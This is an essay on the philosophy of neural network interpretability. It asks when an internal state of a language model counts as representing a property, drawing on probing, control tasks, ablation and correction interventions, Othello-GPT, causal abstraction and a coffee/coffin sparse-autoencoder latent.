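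Suppose an early layer has two units that are each on or off, and all four combinations are equally common. The subject of the input sentence is plural when exactly one unit is on, and singular otherwise. Together the units determine the subject's number, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. But a linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and here it can't do better than guessing, so the linearly usable information is 0. If the next layer contains a unit that is on exactly when the two earlier units differ, a linear probe on that unit can recover the full bit.

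The second layer therefore added 1 bit of usable information and no mutual information. The data processing inequality still holds, as *Data Checklist* (2024) says, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. This description is better than that of Xu and colleagues, who call the result a violation of the inequality. Usable information explains how a network's layers can be useful even though none of them adds information about the input.

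Usable information is also asymmetric, but I don't think this solves the symmetry problem, because the asymmetry only reflects which direction is easier to compute.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption, where it is easy to compute the coded message from the original but very hard to do the opposite. The original therefore has far more usable information about the coded message than the coded message has about the original. But if either stands for the other, the coded message stands for the original.

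### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, so some of its success may come from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much. They applied it to part-of-speech labelling with ELMo, a language model of that period, using 45 tags that distinguish singular from plural nouns.

For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every context. For example, "love" might always get the tag for adverbs. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

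| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was far better at learning arbitrary ones. Its high score is therefore weaker evidence about how ELMo organises grammatical information.

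Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this as a clue to the part of speech. A probe on an untrained layer above ELMo's word vectors still reached 96.3% accuracy, so accuracy alone hardly distinguishes the trained layers from an untrained one.

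The large probe often made an error relevant to the running example, labelling singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the large probe combined separate signs of plurality and of being a proper noun. If so, the probe made a distinction that wasn't present in that form in the activations.

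Pimentel and colleagues reject the contrast between a probe that learns a task and activations that encode it. The two do not differ in terms of mutual information, and the best probe is the most accurate one. The control task has a related weakness, because the random tag depends only on the word, so activations that carry information about the word also carry information about the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption after a surprising result. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way.

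Selectivity roughly measures how much more easily a probe learns the real property than an arbitrary one, but these objections show that it doesn't measure whether information is present. So Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Other papers make the comparison differently. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores probes by how compactly they can describe the labels, and claims that this avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline, such as the word's identity, and another on the baseline plus the activations. The difference in loss is the usable information that the activations add.

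Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to address a specific concern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. Vectors from earlier in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Position therefore can't account for all of their success.

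### Information, usability and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels.

At Level 1, representations are information. Any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so every layer of a network represents the input. This is enough for much engineering work, such as checking whether a layer keeps the information a task needs and discards the rest. But Level 1 can't explain errors as misrepresentations. If the state in the running example were wired backwards, so that it mismatched the subject's number in 900 sentences and matched it in 100, it would still carry 0.531 bits. Level 1 also can't pick out one content from the things a state correlates with, and it doesn't fit imagination well, because an imagined scene need not depend on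 anything in the current environment.

At Level 2, a representation must be usable, meaning that the state carries information relevant to the system's goals, or carries information in a format the system could plausibly use, or both. A successful linear probe is typical evidence. Level 2 supports explanations of how a system *could* produce its behaviour, and it allows for mistakes. If a brain area's task is to detect people, its response to an electrical socket that looks like a face is an error. At Level 1, the same area would correctly represent "face or face-like object", which is a version of the disjunction problem. However, researchers have to supply the task and the kind of decoder, and Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about either. The usable state might also have no effect on what the system does.

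At Level 3, representations are used, meaning they make a causal difference to later processing or behaviour. This supports explanations of how a system actually works, but it doesn't settle what the representations are about. For example, researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and controls the frog's attempts to catch prey, but they still dispute what that region represents.

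Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. But the order matters for the question of aboutness. Harding's criterion belongs at Level 1 if any probe is allowed, and is closer to Level 2 if probes must be simple.

### Whether the criterion is free of intentional notions

Explanations of mutual information often describe it as the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman objects that "knowledge" and "uncertainty" are words for mental states, and instead defines mutual information by its formula, describing entropy as average surprise. "Surprise" is also a word for a mental state, but here it only means −log₂ p. The formula contains probabilities and no term for what a state is about, so in this sense the criterion is free of intentional notions.

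A more serious worry is that the researcher chooses the property Z, the sentences, the threshold and, for usable information, the family of probes. She could have chosen "subject ends in -s" or "nearest noun is plural" as Z, and the network did not determine which property she tested.

The result is objective even though a researcher chooses what to measure, just as a hill's height doesn't depend on a surveyor's choice to measure it. The state carries 0.531 bits about the subject's number over these 1,000 sentences whether or not anyone calculates it. But if the researcher shortens this to "the state represents the subject's number", she treats that property as what the state is about, when only her interest singled it out.

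Sometimes Z itself involves aboutness. Whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge depends on the text's meaning, which comes from its writers and readers. A state that correlates with this fact needn't be about the bridge. If atlases tend to be heavier than novels, a scale's reading carries information about whether a book is about geography, but the reading isn't about geography.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative". The observer is only a set of functions, so it doesn't have to be a mind, but somebody has to choose the set. Baker and colleagues observe that a sufficiently specialised decoder could recover the identity of objects from the retina, and that the rest of a person's brain contains such a decoder. One could therefore say that the retina represents objects for that person but not for an outsider with a simpler decoder. For a language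 model, the corresponding set would be the functions that its later layers compute. The measure would then depend on the network instead of on the researcher's choice of probe, although the researcher would still have to choose Z.

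## Use: when the network acts on that information

A probe can decode information from a state that the later layers don't use. Harding's second criterion excludes such states by requiring the network to use the information to perform its task, which in the running example is predicting the next word.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar case from neuroscience, in which a person watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are drifting. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the dots' directions, while only some affect the judgment. To find out which, researchers usually have to interfere with the system and watch the result.

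### Harding's test

A researcher can write down every calculation that the later layers perform on an activation vector. But those calculations aren't expressed in terms of grammatical number or tense, so they don't show whether or how the later layers extract the subject's number. Harding addresses this by using probes as substitutes for the later layers. If those layers extract number from the activations, some successful probe probably does so in much the same way. Nobody knows which one, so an intervention has to work against all the plausible probes.

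She suggests two limits on which probes are plausible. A probe should be linear, because there is evidence that even highly nonlinear networks read information linearly. It should also be small, so a probe is ruled out if a smaller one of the same kind does just as well. She regards both limits as open to revision, and a full account of the plausible probes as an open problem.

Under the *ablate condition*, an intervention has to reduce the information in an activation vector. Mutual information isn't defined for a single vector, so Harding measures how certain a probe is when it reads the vector. A probe that gives "singular" a probability of 99% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and one that gives each label 50% has an entropy of 1 bit. (It makes no difference here whether the probe is right.) If h is the activation vector, an intervention a meets the condition when it makes every successful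 plausible probe g less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Any increase is enough, even a drop in the probe's confidence from 99% to 95%.

Under the *control condition*, an intervention on one property must preserve the other information in the vector. In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap between "The man with the children" and "at us", and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher reduces the information about number, and BERT becomes undecided between the two, as she predicted. But she has also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, so BERT may be undecided because it can't tell which noun is the subject, rather than whether that noun is singular. To rule this out, the condition requires plausible probes for every other property to make nearly the same predictions before and after the intervention, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

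An *ablate intervention* meets both conditions. If it makes the network's output worse "in an expected way" on a given input, the network uses the information about number on that input.

An anonymous referee gave Harding an example that explains this last phrase. After "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes this to 50% each, the model has lost the information it needed to choose between singular and plural, which is evidence that it was using number. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the tense has changed and the output may be worse, but the model still chooses the singular. Harding would take an unexpected effect like this as a sign that the intervention broke the control condition. She also expects no effect on inputs where the property is irrelevant. Removing number shouldn't affect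 "walked", because it has the same form after "man" and "men".

No experiment can check every probe and every property, and Harding presents the test as an ideal that experiments approximate. Researchers can train several probes for each property and treat them as a sample. They can control for the properties that appear in plausible explanations of the behaviour, and compare the side effects of their intervention with those of a random one of the same size. If two properties are so entangled that no intervention separates them, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

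### Yetman's conditions

Yetman's account adds three conditions to information. The information must be *exploitable*, meaning that the system's behaviour can depend on the state "in a content-relevant way". A map of Toronto meets this condition for someone who can navigate with it, but not for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Exploiting the information must also enable robust *behaviour* related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Finally, the state must play a causal *role* in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

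Testing these conditions requires interventions much like Harding's. If a state carries information about parts of speech, ablating it should make the model worse at identifying parts of speech. If ablating it only makes the model worse at telling dogs from horses, the state doesn't have the required role.

One worry about any account based on information is that it would make everything represent everything. Yetman replies that the role condition prevents this. The owner of the Toronto map does nothing that depends on facts about the printer's ink, so the map carries information about the ink but doesn't represent it. In very different circumstances, the map could come to represent the ink.

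The reply works for ink, but less well for properties that bear on the same behaviour. If most plural subjects end in -s, matching verbs to plural subjects is nearly the same behaviour as matching verbs to subjects that end in -s. The role condition reduces the number of things a state represents, but it can still leave several candidate contents.

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so strictly they support claims like "this state represents number for the task of choosing a verb". Yetman also objects that such claims explain too little. Having a map of Toronto helps to explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any two other places in the city. Similarly, a state that represents number should help to explain the choice of "is" or "are" and also the choice of "it" or "they" in the next sentence.

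This disagreement is smaller than it looks. Yetman accepts that whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and the environment, and that a state can be a representation in one context and not in another, as a sculpture can be a paperweight. A researcher could also run Harding's test on verbs, then on pronouns, and combine the results.

The more important disagreement is about whether use requires success. Someone who always holds the map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost because of how they use it. Yetman therefore requires behaviour to be robust but not necessarily successful. A network might read the subject's number correctly but always pick the wrong verb form. Removing the information about number would leave it guessing, and its accuracy would rise from 0% to 50%. Harding's test counts only worse output as evidence of use, so it would miss this case.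 She recommends testing on inputs where the model succeeds, which avoids such cases without explaining them. It would be simpler to check whether the output changes in an expected way, for better or worse.

### Evidence from ablations

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two criteria for when part of a model represents a concept. *Coactivation* means the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept. *Functional role* means removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and the network can no longer solve common addition problems once the part is removed.

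Freiesleben means that networks represent things the way scientific models do, not the way minds do. In Newton's law of gravity, the variable m represents mass, since increasing it increases the predicted pull. The comparison is a little awkward for a network, because physicists chose m to stand for mass, but nobody chose a direction in activation space to stand for number.

The criteria were meant to test the popular claim that networks store human concepts in single units. Freiesleben finds the evidence for it weak. In a well-known study of image classifiers, Bau and colleagues compared the part of an image where a unit was most active with the part that people had labelled with a concept. Even the best examples they showed overlapped by only about 30%, and a 4% overlap was enough for a unit to count as a detector. In one network, up to 37 units counted as detectors for "airplane". When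 a follow-up study removed units, performance on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case.

Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably have a minor effect too. This doesn't follow, because the units could be backups for one another, in which case removing one would do little and removing all of them would do a lot. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. The house would have burned down without the lightning, but the lightning was still a cause. Researchers can often solve this problem by running a network repeatedly on the same input and removing the suspected causes separately and together. Until they do, a missing effect is much weaker evidence against use than a clear effect is for it.

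An internal state can also have effects that don't appear in the output. Baker and colleagues point out that a state in working memory may affect other parts of the brain even if the remembered fact never turns out to matter. For networks, Harding suggests measuring how an intervention changes the next layer's provisional prediction, because an effect at an early layer may disappear before the output.

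*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) reports a harder result. Harding took the word "ablate" from this paper. Lovering and Pavlick showed image models simple pictures with made-up names. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal layout of ovals with clean edges. There were 18 names, one for each combination of three shapes, three layouts and two kinds of edge. Linear probes could detect shape, layout and edge separately in the activations of all five models. To ablate a concept, the researchers found the direction that best separated its instances and deleted that direction. The probes then mostly failed on the deleted concept and mostly succeeded on the others.

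A "slup" differs from a "dax" only in its layout. After the researchers deleted layout, the classifier that named the pictures still got the layout right far more often than chance, when it should have been unable to tell the two apart. Deleting further directions damaged all the concepts, including those the researchers wanted to keep.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier may rely on a separate representation of the whole combination rather than on its parts, or that the ablation may have failed. Both could be true. The classifier could only get the layout right if the activations still contained information about it, so the ablation left some behind. In Harding's terms, the ablate condition has to hold for every plausible probe, and here it failed for the classifier itself. The experiment does show that the direction a probe finds needn't be the one the rest of the system uses.

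### Look-up tables

Yetman thinks the main rival to explaining a language model by its representations is to treat it as a look-up table, which lists inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has the right answer to every problem it contains but no answer to 13 × 12. If a language model were like this, only much larger and with an element of chance, it would retrieve its responses from patterns memorised in training, and we would not need representations to explain them.

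A look-up table should fail on inputs unlike those in its training data, but language models sometimes succeed on them. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from a different part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, against about 13% when the pairs were shuffled at random. Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did about as well (36%), although those pairs are unlikely to have been in its training data.

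One could reply that a fuzzy lookup table, which matches new inputs to similar stored ones, can handle new inputs too. Yetman imagines a translation program that has stored "cat" and "kitten" and meets the new word "kitty". It compares pairs of letters, finds that "kitty" shares most with "kitten", and outputs "chaton", the French for kitten. Yetman answers that the program's groups of similar words are learned representations of input features. On that answer, a program can have representations just by matching letters. Having representations still distinguishes it from an exact table, but no longer distinguishes systems that grasp something about their subject from systems that compare spellings.

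Yetman also warns against inferring representations from behaviour alone. Suppose Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she finds it. She might have used a map, on her phone or in her head, or she might have tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. To find out, we would have to look at how she did it.

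### Othello-GPT

Researchers have studied both the behaviour and the internal states of Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board, and one move can change many of those colours.

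As Yetman recounts, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the model on millions of game transcripts. Each transcript was a list of moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", with no rules or description of the board. Given the start of a game, the best version continued with a legal move 99.99% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained the model again on data that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on a normal test set, which included positions from the missing quarter.

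They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Nonlinear probes succeeded, but linear ones didn't. Nanda and colleagues (2023) kept the same model but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes worked.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model used these states. At every layer they added a vector that switched a square from "yours" to "mine" or vice versa, and compared the model's predictions before and after. The new predictions fitted the altered board. Yetman concludes that these states meet all four conditions. They carry information about the board in a format that a simple probe can read, and changing them changes the model's play as a changed board would.

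The model doesn't always use its representations of the board, though. Late in a game, it often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. A probe could still find the board state in the activations. This supports Harding's decision to define use for a particular input, since the same kind of state can be used early in a game but not late.

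### Black and white, mine and yours

The labels matter because a linear probe has only one weight for each state. Suppose a state is +1 when a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". The player about to move changes after nearly every move, and +1 means a black disc on Black's turn but a white disc on White's. A linear probe for black discs would therefore need to give the state a positive weight on Black's turns and a negative weight on White's. Adding a state that tracks whose turn it is wouldn't help, for the same reason that a linear probe can't detect when exactly one of two units is on. A nonlinear probe can combine the two states.

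The activations therefore contained information about colour all along. The linear probes failed because of both how the researchers had labelled the squares and how the network stored them. Someone who had stopped after the first experiment might have concluded that the network has no linear representation of the board.

"Mine" and "yours" are better labels than colours for predicting what an intervention will do, because they give a simpler rule. Adding the vector turns "yours" into "mine", whoever's turn it is. In terms of colour, the same vector turns white into black on Black's turns and black into white on White's. The two descriptions give the same prediction in any single position, so the advantage of "mine" and "yours" appears only when comparing across turns.

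Saying that the state is *about* ownership and not colour requires the further assumption that a state's content follows the format in which the network stores it. This is plausible, since later layers have to work with that format, but the experiment doesn't test it. The word "mine" also suggests more than the evidence supports. The model predicts moves for both players and has no side of its own, so "belongs to whoever moves next" would be more accurate. Whether the states concern a board at all, or only the text of transcripts, is a separate question about what determines their content.

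### Is use a purely causal notion?

The definition of mutual information doesn't involve aboutness. If use is only a matter of cause and effect, the use criterion doesn't either, and researchers could establish both mutual information and use without any intentional notion.

But nearly every activation in a network makes some difference to the output, so a criterion that required only causal relevance would bring back the thin sense of "representation". William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, complained in 2017 that researchers treat essentially any causal step between a network's input and output as a representation. The result, in words that Yetman quotes, is "an utterly vacuous outlook".

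Requiring a state to carry information as well as have an effect doesn't narrow things down much, because a typical layer of a working language model carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural and also affects the verb. The use criterion is more demanding because the effect must also suit the information. Harding's phrase for this is "in an expected way", and Yetman's is "content-relevant". Baker and colleagues likewise say researchers must show that the system uses a state in the way its hypothesised content entails.

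This test could be called circular. It is meant to establish what the state is about, but a researcher has to assume that the state is about grammatical number in order to judge that a fall from 99% to 50% for "is" was the expected effect.

This fails as an objection to the test. A doctor who suspects malaria works out what symptoms it would cause and checks for them. She isn't assuming that the patient has malaria, because the symptoms may be absent. In the same way, a researcher can hypothesize that a state represents grammatical number, predict that ablating it will make "is" and "are" equally probable, and find that the model switches to "was" instead, which would count against the hypothesis.

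The charge of circularity has more force against a *definition* of representation. If a state is about number partly because it has the effects that suit a state about number, the definition relies on the notion it was supposed to explain, however good the evidence is.

The best reply is to describe the expected effect without mentioning content. Ablating the state makes the singular and plural forms of the verb about equally probable and leaves everything else, including tense, unchanged. This description refers only to words and probabilities, so researchers can define use in causal terms, one property at a time.

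Even with this reply, a researcher has to explain why an effect on verb forms is the one that suits information about subjects. The obvious explanation is that English verbs should agree with their subjects, or that agreement improves predictions. Both explanations rely on a standard for good output. Harding supplies one by stipulating the task and a measure of how well the system does it. That standard isn't itself an intentional notion, but it isn't a fact about causes inside the network either.

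Even with a standard in place, several contents can fit the same effects. The state in the running example might mean "the subject is plural", which describes the sentence, or "use a plural verb", which is more like an instruction. The basic ablation experiment would give the same result either way. Yetman deliberately covers only descriptive representations, which is reasonable for a definition but doesn't help to decide which kind a given state is.

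More varied experiments could distinguish them. Suppose we prompt the model to make every verb disagree with its subject, and it does. If the state still indicates a plural for "keys" while the model writes "is", the descriptive reading fits better. Joshi and colleagues make the general point by comparing interpretability to a first meeting with speakers of an unknown language. A word that seems to mean "cold" might refer to temperature or to discomfort, or be a metaphor, and each kind of interaction rules out only some of these possibilities. In their view, the usual interventions can't determine what a feature means.

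### When a mapping is too powerful

Some researchers propose a whole algorithm for the network instead of a label for one state. In causal abstraction, a framework developed by Geiger and colleagues, a researcher writes a simple algorithm and looks for parts of the network that correspond to its variables. For the running example, the algorithm could set N to the number of the subject, then output "is" if N is singular and "are" if it is plural.

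The researcher tests the correspondence by swapping activations between partner sentences, as Yao and colleagues did. She copies the activations that supposedly correspond to N from "The keys to the cabinet" to "The key to the cabinets". Making the same swap to N in the algorithm changes its output to "are". If the network's output changes in the same way for nearly all such pairs, the algorithm is a good abstraction of the network.

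A variable may not correspond to any one neuron, so researchers usually learn a mapping between activations and variables. The mapping is nearly always linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that causal abstraction becomes trivial unless the mapping is restricted. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any network can be made to match any algorithm by choosing a suitable mapping.

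Since different sentences almost always produce different activations, a complicated enough mapping could identify the sentence, compute the subject's number itself, and assign the result to N. When the researcher changes N, the mapping could supply whatever activation vector makes the later layers output "are". Every swap would succeed, although the network had never computed the subject's number. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a standard test of choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Their mappings achieved a perfect score with language models that had random weights and therefore couldn't do the task.

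This is the same problem that unlimited probes caused for information, and it shows how much Harding's test depends on her limits on plausible probes. Even when we intervene on a network, we still have to assume something about how it encodes things. Requiring a linear mapping avoids the triviality, but some concepts may not be linear, and Othello-GPT shows that linearity can depend on how a concept is labelled. A better limit would admit only mappings that the network's own next layers could compute, but nobody has a general method for identifying them.

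### When an intervention creates its own effect

Even linear interventions can mislead. Makelov and colleagues described how changing activations along one direction can have exactly the predicted effect, though the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Suppose part of a layer consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but later layers would favour "is" if it were positive and "are" if it were negative. So singular subjects give (1, 0) and plural subjects give (−1, 0), and neither number affects the verb, which the network chooses by another route.

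A researcher intervenes along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers increase equally. Readings along it are 0.71 for singular subjects and −0.71 for plural ones, so it looks like a good candidate for representing grammatical number. She takes a singular sentence and changes its reading from 0.71 to −0.71, which subtracts 1 from both numbers and turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The later layers then favour "are", as she predicted, but they do so because the negative second number switches on a mechanism that is never active in ordinary sentences.

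Harding's test could go wrong in the same way. Deleting the diagonal component turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). A probe that reads the first number then assigns a lower probability to the subject being singular, so the ablate condition holds. The second number never varies in ordinary sentences, so probes for other properties would have learned nothing from it, and their outputs would probably not change. The network also assigns a lower probability to "is", as expected. The test would therefore count the first number as used, although it has no influence on the verb.

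The example is artificial, but Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. One safeguard is to check whether the altered activations resemble any that the network produces on its own. Harding warns that an intervention can push a vector far from its usual values and cause strange behaviour. The danger is greater here because the behaviour looks normal. The danger also affects steering experiments, including the one behind Yetman's view that the Golden Gate Bridge latent appears to meet all four conditions. In that experiment, researchers set the latent to ten times its original value.

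Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the result of an intervention no more strongly than the experiment allows. If changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, researchers can conclude that changing them affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that they have found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

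## Misrepresentation: when an internal state can be wrong

A state can carry information about something, and have effects that suit that information, without anything counting as a mistake. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age. If a tree grows two rings in one year, a forester who counts them will get the age wrong, but the rings themselves aren't mistaken. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Jerry Fodor disagreed about what gives a state its content, but all three treated the possibility of error as what separates representing something from merely varying with it.

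Harding's third criterion is that an activation vector should be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property in question on some input. Her reason is partly practical. Showing that a network uses some information helps explain why it succeeds, but researchers also want to explain why it fails, usually so that they can fix it.

### Faces in electric outlets

Baker and colleagues give the example of an electric outlet that looks like a face. If the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, responds to the outlet exactly as it does to a face, the response seems to be a mistake. But the region's activity correlates better with "a face or something face-like" than with "a face", and on the broader description the response is correct.

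Fodor's disjunction problem arises if a state represents whatever it correlates with. Things that seem to trigger the state by mistake also correlate with it, so they can be added to its content with an "or", and then the state is no longer mistaken. This works for every apparent mistake, so a theory of representation needs a reason to rule out such additions.

Setting a task, such as detecting people, gives one reason to call a response an error, but the researcher has to supply the task. If the region's task were to flag anything worth a second look, its response to an outlet would be correct.

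We could instead look at how the rest of the brain decodes activity in the region. The patterns for faces and outlets may differ slightly, and the study that supplied Baker and colleagues' pictures did report differences. A complicated decoder might separate the two patterns where a simple linear one can't. If the brain's own decoder is limited in this way, its errors on borderline cases count as misrepresentations. This approach also requires someone to specify what the decoder is supposed to separate.

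An internal state's effects help more in deciding what it represents. When a hand closes on empty air, some internal state has caused a movement that would have suited a real object, and a researcher can look for that state. Electrical stimulation of the brain region that responds to faces makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. None of these effects involves outlets, which is a reason to say that the region represents "face" rather than "face or outlet".

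### Harding's correct intervention

Harding also explains a representation's incorrectness by its effects. On her account, a representation of a property is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a label that it doesn't have.

She distinguishes this from not representing the property at all. Suppose the state in the running example were stuck on singular. It would mismatch the subject in all 500 sentences with plural subjects, but it would carry no information about number, so by her account it would misrepresent nothing. (A stopped clock seems different, since people do say that it tells the wrong time. But a clockmaker gave the clock its job.)

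To test for misrepresentation, a researcher has to change what the later layers take the state to indicate. As with ablation, Harding uses plausible probes as stand-ins for those layers. The later layers interpret an activation vector as indicating a certain label if every successful plausible probe reads that label from it. An intervention a meets the *modify condition* for a target q, a set of probabilities over the labels, if it moves every such probe g closer to the target:

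D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h))

Here h is the activation vector and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the target puts all its probability on one label, D is −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to that label.

A *modify intervention* meets both this condition and the control condition, so it leaves the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. A *correct intervention* is a modify intervention whose target is the property's true value for the input. An activation vector misrepresents a property if and only if a correct intervention improves the network's output "in an expected way".

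Suppose a researcher blames BERT's rejection of "John danced waltzes across the room" on BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. The probes on some layer give the true label, "noun", a probability of 25%, so the divergence is 2 bits. The researcher changes the activations until the probes give "noun" 50%, which reduces the divergence to 1 bit, while probes still classify "danced" as a verb. If BERT then gives "grammatical" a higher probability, that layer misrepresented "waltzes". If BERT's judgement doesn't change, the researcher has to look at another layer or give up the explanation.

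Several existing methods come close to this. They repeatedly nudge the activation vector in the direction that most reduces a probe's error on the true label. Harding points out that they use only one probe and that nothing stops the nudges from disturbing other properties. She suggests adding a penalty whenever the readings of the probes for those properties change.

Harding's definition can classify a correct state as a misrepresentation. Suppose the subject is singular, the probes already give "singular" 80%, and the network gives "is" 60%. Changing the state so that the probes give 95% satisfies the modify condition and might raise "is" to 85%. The definition then implies that the original state misrepresented the subject, although every probe read it correctly. Harding advises researchers to look for misrepresentation on inputs where the network fails, which avoids most such cases.

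The test doesn't exclude errors where the internal state is right and a later layer goes wrong. Baker and colleagues call this misuse. When someone wears prism glasses, which shift the apparent position of things, their visual system still carries good information about where an object is, but they reach to one side of it. If a network's later layers underuse a correct reading, amplifying that reading could correct the output, and the test would place the error in the wrong part of the network. It would be safer to require that the probes favour the wrong label before the intervention.

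### Wrong about the subject, right about the nearest noun

Now suppose the state in the running example tracks the grammatical number of the noun nearest the verb. In 900 of the 1,000 sentences, that noun has the same number as the subject. In the other 100, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, it has the opposite number, as "cabinets" does in "The key to the cabinets".

The state is therefore wrong about the subject's number 100 times and never wrong about the nearest noun's. It carries 0.531 bits about the subject's number and 1 bit about the nearest noun's, since half of the nearest nouns are plural. If a state represented whatever it carried the most information about, this one would represent the nearest noun's number and never be wrong. That rule always favours the property that makes a state look most reliable.

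Harding's test gives a different result for each property. On "The key to the cabinets", the state has its plural value and the network favours "are". A probe for the subject's number gives "singular" a probability of only 10%, because the plural value occurred with a plural subject 90% of the time in the probe's training data. When the researcher switches the state to its singular value, the probability of "singular" rises to 90% and the network favours "is". The output has improved as expected, so by this test the state misrepresented the subject's number.

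If she tests for the nearest noun's number instead, the true label is "plural" and the probe already gives it almost 100% probability, so she has nothing to correct.

| Proposed content of the state | Information carried | Wrong readings in 1,000 | Divergence from the truth on "The key to the cabinets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject | 0.531 bits | 100 | 3.32 bits |
| Number of the nearest noun | 1 bit | 0 | About 0 bits |

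The network writes the wrong verb under either label. Under the first label, the error occurs because the state is wrong, whereas under the second, the state is right but the later layers misuse it to choose the verb.

So the judgment of misrepresentation depends on the researcher's choice of the subject's number as the property and subject–verb agreement as the task. English sometimes matches the verb to the nearer noun, as in "Neither the key nor the cabinets are here". On a task made up of such sentences, following the nearer noun would be right.

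Switching the state to singular also changes what probes decode about the nearest noun, which violates the control condition. If the layer stores both facts only in this state, no intervention can correct one without changing the other, so this is one of the entangled cases that Harding allows to be indeterminate. A researcher who forgot to control for the nearest noun would find a clear case of misrepresentation, but only because of that omission.

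### The coffee latent

The same question comes up for real units whenever a latent activates on something its label doesn't cover. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, published in January 2026, gives several examples. The researchers used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and existing sparse autoencoders for its 32 layers, each with about 32,000 latents. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the labels.

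One latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but in the researchers' sample text it was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and the researchers concluded that this latent responds to the token "coff".

They also steered the latent in the negative direction and gave the model the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". Without steering, the model immediately wrote about a coffin. With steering, it avoided the word "coffin" and used others such as "casket".

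The latent's triggers and effects both fit the content "the token 'coff'". On that reading, the latent is correct when it activates on "coffin", and the label "references to coffee" is wrong. If the label did give the latent's content, the latent would be wrong about every coffin, but there's no sign that the network represented the coffin as coffee. Its unsteered text sensibly continued a sentence about a funeral. Steering removed a word containing "coff" but kept the burial in the text, as we'd expect from a state tied to those letters.

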